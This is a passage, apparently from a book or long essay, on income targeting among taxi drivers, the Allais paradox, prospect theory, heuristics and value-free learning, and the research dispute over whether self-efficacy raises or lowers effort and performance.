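Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found signs of a different kind of target in the 2013 records, which covered more than 37,000 drivers. Among drivers who had finished a trip after 8.5 hours of work, the average chance of stopping was 13.2%. A driver who had earned about $26 (10%) more than usual that day was about 3% more likely to stop, in relative terms. If the extra $26 had all come in the eighth hour, he was 10% more likely to stop. Extra money from the first four hours had little or no effect.

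A fixed target can't explain this, because $26 brings a driver equally close to $200 whenever he earns it. Thakral and Tô propose that the target moves after each trip:

new target = 0.84 × old target + 0.16 × what he now expects to earn that day

They estimate that the target adjusts for about 40% of a surprise within an hour and 90% within four hours. A driver who earns an unexpected $26 is therefore about $16 ahead of his target an hour later, but less than $3 ahead after four hours. The fixed target of 1997 is the case where the target never moves. If it moved instantly, surprises would have no effect and the driver would be an ordinary maximiser.

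A reference that moves towards the current state is odd for a controller, since a thermostat whose setting drifted towards the room's temperature would soon stop heating the room. The moving reference makes more sense as part of how people feel about gains and losses. It may also help explain why many people prefer rising payments to falling ones with the same total, even though the falling ones pay more of the money sooner. People who compare each payment with last month's would see every rise as a gain.

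Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reference Dependence* that no target is necessary. They analysed nearly 28 million trips from the summer of 2012 with a model of a driver who, after each trip, compares what he can expect to earn by continuing with the value of his time. A long trip from Manhattan to Queens or the Bronx pays well but leaves him where passengers are scarce, so a large recent fare is a sign of poor earnings to come, which gives him a good reason to go home. Drivers also take more breaks late in a shift, which lowers average hourly earnings on long shifts and makes low pay appear to lead to long hours. The model has no reference point, but it reproduces both the negative elasticities of 1997 and the effect of recent earnings.

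The two groups disagree partly about what drivers earn after a good hour. Thakral and Tô report that unusually high recent earnings predict slightly better earnings afterwards, after allowing for place, time and weather. Buchholz and colleagues stress the opposite pattern after long trips. One way to settle this would be to look at drivers who earned an extra $26 from several short trips within Manhattan. A moving target would still make them more likely to stop, but they would have no reason to under Buchholz and colleagues' explanation.

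Studies of other workers are also divided. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* used the random losses Singapore drivers have when passengers cancel, and found that they responded as income targeting predicts. In *Labor Supply under Temporary Wage Increases*, Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026) gave randomly chosen sellers of a street paper in Sweden a 25% bonus on each copy for one issue. The sellers worked longer hours and took fewer days off.

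As part of an experiment in *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply*, Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025) gave market vendors in India unexpected cash in the morning. An earlier version of the paper rejected income targets. Thakral and Tô point out that a target that adjusts during the day could have risen to include the cash before the vendors went home.

The clearest case of a target comes from *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson's study of 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya. Many of the drivers treated the cash they needed that day as their target. Dupas and Robinson suggest that they use this rule to keep themselves going, because the work is exhausting and they are strongly tempted to stop early. This fits Powers's hierarchy quite well, since a higher goal sets the reference for a lower one. It also fits a person who knows his own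 weaknesses and chooses a rule because of what he expects it to do.

### A ten per cent chance of £1,000

A thermostat acts on the difference between two present signals. A lottery ticket with a 10% chance of £1,000 provides no such difference, because its owner has neither won nor lost before the draw. A controller could perceive the ticket's average payoff, £100, but it would then treat the ticket like £100 in cash, which few people do.

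Suppose a woman wants £500 and can have either £100 in cash or the ticket. "Reduce the error" doesn't tell her which to take, because there are several ways to combine the errors she might end up with:

| What she tries to minimise | £100 in cash | Ticket | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 400 | 500 | the cash |
| Average squared error | 160,000 | 250,000 | the cash |
| Chance of having less than £500 | 100% | 90% | the ticket |

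Each row is an expected utility calculation. The utility is minus the error in the first row and minus the squared error in the second. In the third, it is 1 for reaching £500 and 0 for falling short.

One of Vaniver's readers asked how a controller would choose between actions that might create some lives and end others, with different probabilities. A basic control loop can't represent probabilities or look ahead, so Vaniver answered with the controller that simulates its plans, and conceded that it would need something like a utility function to rank them.

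Unlike a textbook maximiser, such a controller would evaluate one plan at a time and switch only when a new plan is better than the current one, so its choice would depend on the order in which it evaluates the plans. Vaniver connected this with the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they have it.

Vaniver concedes slightly too much to expected utility. A function that ranks distributions doesn't have to average the utilities of their outcomes. It could, for example, take the average payoff and subtract a penalty for the spread. This matters because many people make choices that no average of utilities can reproduce.

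### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone draws a ball from an urn that contains 80 red balls, 19 green ones and 1 blue one. You choose first between A and B, then between C and D:

| Lottery | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
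| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people choose B and C. In the first choice they will probably win nothing either way, so they may as well try for £1,200. In the second they can have £1,000 for certain and don't want to risk it. Each reason sounds sensible, but together the choices violate the independence axiom, because both lotteries in each pair pay the same if a red ball is drawn.

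To see that no utilities fit, write U for the utility of each amount. Choosing C over D requires

U(1,000) > 0.8 × U(1,000) + 0.19 × U(1,200) + 0.01 × U(0)

which means that 0.2 × U(1,000) is greater than 0.19 × U(1,200) + 0.01 × U(0). Choosing B over A requires

0.81 × U(0) + 0.19 × U(1,200) > 0.8 × U(0) + 0.2 × U(1,000)

which means that 0.2 × U(1,000) is less than the same sum. Disliking risk in the usual economic sense, where each extra pound is worth less than the one before, can't help, because the contradiction holds for any utilities.

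A controller that ranked lotteries by their average payoff minus 0.3 times their standard deviation would make both popular choices, scoring A at 80, B at 87, C at 1,000 and D at 989. But it would also refuse a free ticket with a 5% chance of £1,000, because the penalty for spread is larger than the average payoff of £50. It is easy to abandon expected utility, but harder to find a replacement that doesn't lead to bad choices in other cases.

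Defenders of expected utility can reply that the table leaves out part of what people care about. Someone who chooses D and draws the blue ball gets nothing after having a 99% chance of at least £1,000, which is very frustrating. Someone who gets nothing from B had an 81% chance of that result and will be much less frustrated. If the two outcomes are "£0 and considerable frustration" and "£0 and a little frustration", they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

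*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also describes a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets the treat. If she cared only about who gets it, the expected utility of the toss would be an average of the utilities of giving it to each child, which can't be higher than both. It seems obvious that she also values fairness, and that a description of the outcomes should include it.

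The reply is convincing about the mother, because she would say that she wanted to be fair and would presumably be fair in other ways too. The urn case needs similar evidence, because an observer who may add frustration to any outcome after seeing the choice can make expected utility fit every choice, as Tyler's construction did. Researchers would need to measure the frustration separately, or find that people who feel it more strongly choose C more often.

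### Weighting the chances

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains the Allais choices without adding emotions to the outcomes. People value gains and losses from a reference point, and they weight each chance by more or less than its probability. A later version from 1992 comes with typical values for its settings. On these, a 19% chance counts as 0.254, a 20% chance as 0.261 and a 99% chance as 0.912, while £1,200 is worth 1.174 times as much as £1,000. If £1,000 for certain is worth 1, then

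A = 0.261 × 1 = 0.261

B = 0.254 × 1.174 = 0.298

C = 1

D = 0.254 × 1.174 + (0.912 − 0.254) × 1 = 0.956

so the theory predicts B and C. The drop from certainty to 99% costs a great deal, while the drop from 20% to 19% costs hardly anything.

These weights are not beliefs, because a person can know that there are 99 winning balls in the urn and still choose as if there were only 91. The reference point isn't quite a set point, because people welcome outcomes above it, whereas a controller would treat the excess as an error. Prospect theory still assigns values to outcomes and weights to chances, but it changes the formula that combines them.

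### Contests with learned models

Allais's example shows that expected utility theory mispredicts some choices, but not how large its errors are across ordinary gambles. In a 2021 study in *Science*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues compared theories on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier experiments had used. They turned the theories into neural networks with different restrictions. One network had to assign a utility to every amount of money and average the utilities, weighted by probability. Another could also reweight the probabilities, as in prospect theory, and the least restricted could use all the information about both gambles together.

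The networks that reweighted probabilities predicted people's choices better than the expected utility networks, and the unrestricted network did better still. Its advantage suggests that how people evaluate a gamble depends on what they are comparing it with. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model with two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, which it mixed differently for different pairs of gambles. It predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network. On this evidence, people's choices among gambles follow from payoffs and probabilities, but not by one fixed formula.

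Part of the pattern may arise because the participants were online. Tobias Thomas and colleagues, including Straub and Rothkopf, reported in 2024 that these participants often failed to choose the plainly better of two gambles. They attributed this to people choosing more randomly online than in a laboratory. When they added such noise to a network trained on laboratory data, it predicted the online choices better than the other models that had not learned from the online data.

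In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including ones with gambles. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. Its predictions also remained accurate after some changes to the stories and structure of the tasks.

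Critics doubt that Centaur reaches its answers as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people typically recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced a task's instructions with an instruction to always choose a particular letter. Centaur still tended to give the answers people had given under the original instructions, which suggests it relied more on patterns in the data than on understanding the task.

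In the dispute over beliefs and values, models like Centaur are most useful for measuring how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If a theory of gambling predicts much worse than Centaur, it fails to capture a pattern in the data. But Centaur can predict a choice correctly without showing whether the person compared two values, followed a rule of thumb or did something else. Neither contest included perceptual control theory, which would have needed an added function for ranking gambles to take part.

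### Choosing without computing values

A person might have neither set points nor computed values. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain does not, by default, represent economic value and use it to choose. By economic value they meant a quantity on a single scale that lets a person compare things as different as apples and holidays. Many neurons become more active when an animal is offered something it likes better. But a better offer also attracts more attention and makes the animal expect a different taste, so the activity could represent attention or expected taste instead of value.

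Hayden and Niv point to rules of thumb that can produce choices without any such scale. The priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter and two colleagues proposed in 2006, is a good example. For gambles that involve only gains, it goes like this:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance.
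3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger prize.

In the Allais choices, the worst outcome is £1,000 in C and £0 in D, so the rule picks C at the first step. A and B both have a worst outcome of £0, with chances of 80% and 81%, so the rule goes on to the third step and picks B for its £1,200. The rule makes both popular choices without using utilities. However, it would also prefer an 81% chance of £101 to a 90% chance of £100, because the chances of getting nothing, 19% and 10%, differ by only 9 points. Probably few people would share that preference.

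Daniel Bennett, Yael Niv and Angela Langdon made a related case about learning, also in 2021. Many models of learning store an estimate of how much reward each action brings, then choose the action with the higher estimate. In their alternative, the learner stores only tendencies to act. For a choice between left and right, the tendency can be a single number m:

chance of going left = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

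After going left and getting a reward r, the learner raises m by r times the chance it had of going right. If it starts at m = 0 and gets a reward of 1 for going left, its chance of going left next time rises from 50% to 62%. A second such reward raises this to 71%. The learner has learned which way to go without storing how much reward either direction gives.

The two kinds of learner should choose differently when their options are paired in new ways. Suppose people learn to choose between A, which pays 3, and B, which pays 2, and separately between C, which pays 1, and D, which pays nothing. They then choose between B and C for the first time. Someone who has stored the payoffs takes B, but someone who has stored only tendencies takes C, because she has learned to avoid B and pick C. Tilmann Klein and colleagues reported in 2017 that people make mistakes of this sort. This is evidence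 against people storing each option's payoff on one scale, but they could instead be storing how good each option is relative to its usual alternative, which would still be a kind of value.

Bennett and colleagues' learner is more like the habits in the previous section than the goal-directed rats. A learner that stored only tendencies would have failed Adams and Dickinson's test, because it would have had nothing to revise until it pressed the lever and tasted the pellets again. A driver who stored only tendencies would also be stuck when her usual road closed, because she would have no tendency to take a lane she had never tried. Something must also supply the reward r and treat 3 as better than 2, even if this affects only what the learner does next time.

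Those who think the brain computes values can cite a 2020 study by Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues. They offered monkeys different amounts of different juices and passed weak electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex, the area behind the eyes where many of the supposed value neurons are. Stimulation during an offer made the monkeys choose as if that offer were worth more, while stronger currents disrupted their choices. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the brain activity and the choices changed as a result. It doesn't show that the brain values everything on a single scale, since the current may have made one juice seem tastier without affecting any such scale. Experimenters could test this by offering the monkeys something unlike juice, such as rest or the company of another monkey, and seeing whether the same current raised its value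 too.

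## The dispute over self-belief in human motivation

Psychologists who study motivation at work often ask people directly what they believe, instead of inferring it from their choices. They ask most about self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do a particular task. Albert Bandura, who introduced the concept, held that people with more self-efficacy try harder and perform better. Edwin Locke, who had spent 25 years studying how goals affect performance, agreed. William Powers and the work psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver argued that self-efficacy could also have the opposite effect, because someone who thinks she has nearly reached her goal has little reason to try hard.

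### How confidence can reduce effort

Suppose a student wants 80 marks in an exam. She would get 50 if she took it now, and each hour of study adds 5 marks. She keeps studying as long as there is an error:

error = marks she wants − marks she thinks she would get now

If a student judges her preparation correctly, she studies for 6 hours and gets 80. If she always overestimates it by 10 marks, she stops after 4 hours and gets 70. Her overconfidence makes her stop too early, just as a candle beside a thermostat's sensor makes the heating shut off too early.

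Confidence may also lead her to aim higher. If she aimed for 95, she would study for 7 hours and get 85. Confidence makes her study longer only if it raises her goal by more than it raises her estimate of her progress. It could also keep her from giving up, if she would otherwise have thought 80 impossible.

Confidence can reduce effort even when it is accurate, but in this loop only overconfidence lowers the mark. A student who really would get 60 now also studies for only 4 hours and reaches her target of 80.

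Vancouver and Kendall (2006), in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, tested something similar. They asked students, usually two days before a class exam, what grade they would get if they took it immediately. Students planned to study less for the exams on which they gave higher estimates. This might not have surprised Bandura, who had accepted in *Self efficacy mechanism in human agency* (1982) that very confident people may put little effort into preparation. It would not surprise a decision theorist either, because a student who is already well prepared gains less from another hour's work.

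### The same players over many games

Vancouver's best-known experiments used Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colours from feedback on each guess. Players can use the same method in every game, although the pattern changes. In *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001) compared each player's confidence and performance from one game to the next.

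Players who were more confident on average also did better on average, with a correlation of 0.54, according to Vancouver, in *Response to Bandura*. But when a player was more confident than usual, he tended to do worse in the next game. Some invented scores show how both can be true:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled player's confidence | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Skilled player's score | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
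| Weaker player's confidence | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Weaker player's score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Each player's score falls as his confidence rises, with a correlation of −1. But across all six games the correlation is 0.71, because the skilled player has both more confidence and higher scores. Comparing a player with himself removes the effect of skill, if his skill stays the same.

Goal research had already produced a similar puzzle. Locke (1991), in *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory*, notes that people with hard goals are less likely than people with easy goals to expect success, yet they perform better. But among people with the same goal, those who expect to reach it perform better. Measures of self-efficacy avoid this problem by asking everyone about the same levels of performance.

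In a 2001 study, players who reported higher goals than usual did worse in the next game, although both theories predict that higher goals improve performance. Vancouver suspected that players were reporting the score they expected, to avoid looking silly. In a second study, the experimenters assigned the goals themselves, and harder goals did improve performance. Higher reported goals were still associated with worse scores, so Vancouver called that relationship spurious. But players had reported their confidence in much the same way, so the negative relationship between confidence and performance could have been spurious too.

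Arithmetic alone can produce a weak relationship of this kind. If someone plays ten games of pure luck and scores above his own average in one, his other nine scores must average slightly below it. Measured from his average, each score then has a correlation of about −0.11 with the next. If his confidence simply followed his last score, confidence would seem to make him do worse.

To test whether confidence was the cause, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, raised it experimentally, and the players did worse in the next game. LearnLab's *Overconfidence in Self-Efficacy*, a page on an educational research wiki, describes one Mastermind study that raised confidence by having the computer set the answers to the first few puzzles to match the players' guesses. Raising confidence experimentally gives much better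 evidence than a correlation, but players who solved puzzles this way may also have had less practice at using the clues.

In the second study of 2002, the experimenters counted logical errors, which are guesses that conflict with information the player already has. Vancouver proposes that playing well requires a lower-level goal of thinking through the clues, and that confident players believe too soon that they have thought enough. The logical errors fit this explanation, but the experimenters could not measure the lower-level loop. Vancouver argues that people may not be aware of the errors in their own control loops, so asking them would be of little use.

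### What the pooled studies found

Bandura and Locke (2003), in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, replied that nine meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies, contradicted Vancouver's findings. They also objected that Mastermind depends largely on luck. Vancouver answered that the experimenters had left out games that players solved on the first guess, and that some players did consistently better than others, which would not happen in a game of pure chance.

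The meta-analyses are less decisive than they seem, because pooling studies that compare different people doesn't remove the effect of skill. When some researchers adjusted for each person's past performance to remove it, the link between self-efficacy and later performance usually became negligible. Bandura thought this adjustment also removed part of self-efficacy's own effect, because self-efficacy had helped to produce the past performance. Vancouver accepts that Bandura could be right, so he prefers to compare the same person at different times.

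Other researchers who tracked the same people over time often found that self-efficacy neither raised nor lowered performance. Richard, Diefendorff and Martin (2006), in *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation*, followed students through course exams and, in a separate study, people learning a task on a computer. In both studies, doing well raised a person's self-efficacy afterwards, but higher self-efficacy did not lead to better performance.

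Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, pooled the studies that compared people with themselves. People tend to get better with practice and to become more confident as they do, so Sitzmann and Yeo also calculated the correlations after removing any steady trend:

| Correlation within a person | With trend | Trend removed |
|---|---|---|
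| Self-efficacy and later performance | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Past performance and later self-efficacy | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The 0.06 was not statistically significant. The correlation between self-efficacy and later performance ranged from −0.02 to 0.33 under different conditions, so the average was not clearly negative under any of them. These figures count against the claim that confidence generally drives performance, but they don't support the claim that it generally lowers performance. The student's loop allows for an average near zero, because confidence can raise her goal as well as her estimate of her progress. That also makes the theory hard to refute unless its proponents specify in advance which effect will be larger.

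Bandura criticised Vancouver's studies again in 2012, listing 20 alleged faults. Vancouver called 15 of them false or mostly false and the other five true but trivial. One concerned the students' exams, where higher self-efficacy had gone with slightly worse performance at a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Newer software gave 0.051. Vancouver was right that this hardly matters, since the estimated effect had not changed, but a result so close to the limit was already weak evidence. The experiment was meant to test the effect of self-efficacy on how long students planned to study, and that effect remained negative with the new software.

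### Deciding how long to try

The evidence is clearer about time than about performance. *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* (Beck and Schmidt, 2015) describes an experiment that Vancouver and two colleagues published in 2008. People had three minutes to click on as many randomly moving squares on a screen as they could, one at a time. They learned each square's size in advance and chose how long to allow for it, from 0 to 10 seconds, where 0 meant skipping it.

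The smaller the square, the more often people skipped it. But when they did try a small square, they allowed more time for it than for a large one. Low confidence therefore made people less willing to start, but led them to allow more time once they had decided to try.

Smaller squares were harder, so the experiment doesn't separate people's beliefs about the task from its actual difficulty. It does show that people were planning ahead, because they chose the time before the attempt began, when there was no error on the screen to correct.

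Beck and Schmidt predicted that confidence would reduce effort mainly when time was short. They tracked people's confidence through a mathematics test and found that confident people were most likely to spend less time on a problem when time was short. Spending a moderate amount of time on each problem also gave the best overall results under those conditions. In a second study, they changed people's confidence experimentally and again found that people used it to divide their time between competing demands.

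Spending less time on each problem can raise a person's total score. Suppose the first minute on a problem earns 1 mark, the second 5 and the third 1. With 12 minutes and plenty of problems, someone who spends one minute on each gets 12 marks, someone who spends two gets 36 and someone who spends three gets 28. To choose well, people must compare what another minute would add on this problem with what it would add on the next. That comparison requires predictions and a common scale for the results, and a control loop that works until its own error is zero has neither.

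In a 2014 experiment, Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues made one group of people more confident than another about solving anagrams. The more confident group put less effort into each task and did it less well, but got through more tasks. Within each group, however, more confident people did better, with an average correlation of 0.35, probably because they were better at anagrams. The sign of the relationship between confidence and performance therefore depends on whether differences in skill can affect the result, as well as on whether researchers compare people with each other or with themselves.

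### People who set themselves harder goals

Locke objected more broadly to feedback as a theory of motivation, because a thermostat only reduces errors, while people also create them. A runner who has covered 10 kilometres in 50 minutes may decide to do it in 48. Bandura called this discrepancy production, and thought people normally set a challenging goal and then put in the effort they expect it to need. Locke argued that if people mainly wanted to remove discrepancies, they could lower their goals to match what they had already done, or have no goals at all.

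That doesn't follow from Powers's theory, because a loop in his hierarchy gets its reference from a higher loop and cannot lower that reference to escape an error. The runner might have a higher loop that controls how fast she improves, much as the driver on the icy road had one that controlled accident risk. If its reference is an improvement of 2 minutes a year, once she has reached 48 minutes it will set her a target of 46 for the following year, creating an error in the lower loop to reduce an error in the higher one.

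Locke replied that this only moves the problem back a step. He asked why people would have a hierarchy of goals at all if they ultimately want to reduce tension. But Powers's loops need not share that aim, since each one only brings its own perception to the reference it receives. Locke's question is harder to answer when it is about where the highest references come from, which Powers left open. Locke doubted that inborn goals could explain the great variety of things people pursue, and an inherited reference for blood glucose does little to explain why someone wants to run 10 kilometres faster.

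The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, who use control theory, also proposed that people monitor their rate of progress. In their theory, progress faster than a reference rate feels good, slower progress feels bad, and progress at exactly that rate produces no feeling. Locke objected that they had no data for this, and that people who just reach a goal are at least fairly satisfied. People who exceed it are even more satisfied, which is hard to explain with an ordinary control loop.

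An experimenter could test the idea with the runner. Suppose she unexpectedly finishes in 46 minutes in the first year. If she is controlling her rate of improvement at 2 minutes a year, she is a year ahead and should be content to aim for 46 again. Bandura would expect her success to make her more ambitious and aim for perhaps 44. In either case, choosing 44 over 35 would depend on what she thought she could do.

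### Confidence as a belief inside the loop

Vancouver and Purl (2017), in *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance*, put the opposing effects into one model. Self-efficacy makes the simulated person more willing to take on a goal, but can reduce effort once she is pursuing it. With both processes running, the model reproduced the results of a 2010 study in which the effect of self-efficacy depended on how ambiguous people's feedback was. This fits the student's case, since a mark of 50 on a mock exam would make it harder for her to imagine she was at 60. Vancouver and Purl already knew the results they were reproducing, so the match shows that the two processes can explain the pattern, but is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

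Locke complained in 1991 that control theorists made their theory plausible by borrowing from others. He counted 33 hypotheses in one recent version and traced 15 of them, or parts of them, to research on goals and eight to theories about expectancy, a person's estimate of how likely effort is to succeed. "Where, in all this, is control theory?" he asked. In Vancouver's work, control theory contributes the feedback loop, which explains when people stop and why confidence can make them stop too soon. But the loop includes a belief, so this branch of control theory does not explain behaviour without beliefs.

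Self-efficacy is a belief in a much fuller sense than a thermostat's reading is. It can be wrong, as it was when the computer let players win, and it changes with evidence about how well a person has done. It also affects several decisions at once. Someone who wrongly thinks he is bad at clicking on small squares will skip some he could have hit and allow too much time for the ones he tries. A change in how much he cares about hitting squares would not explain both errors, because caring less would explain only the skipping and caring more would explain only the extra time.
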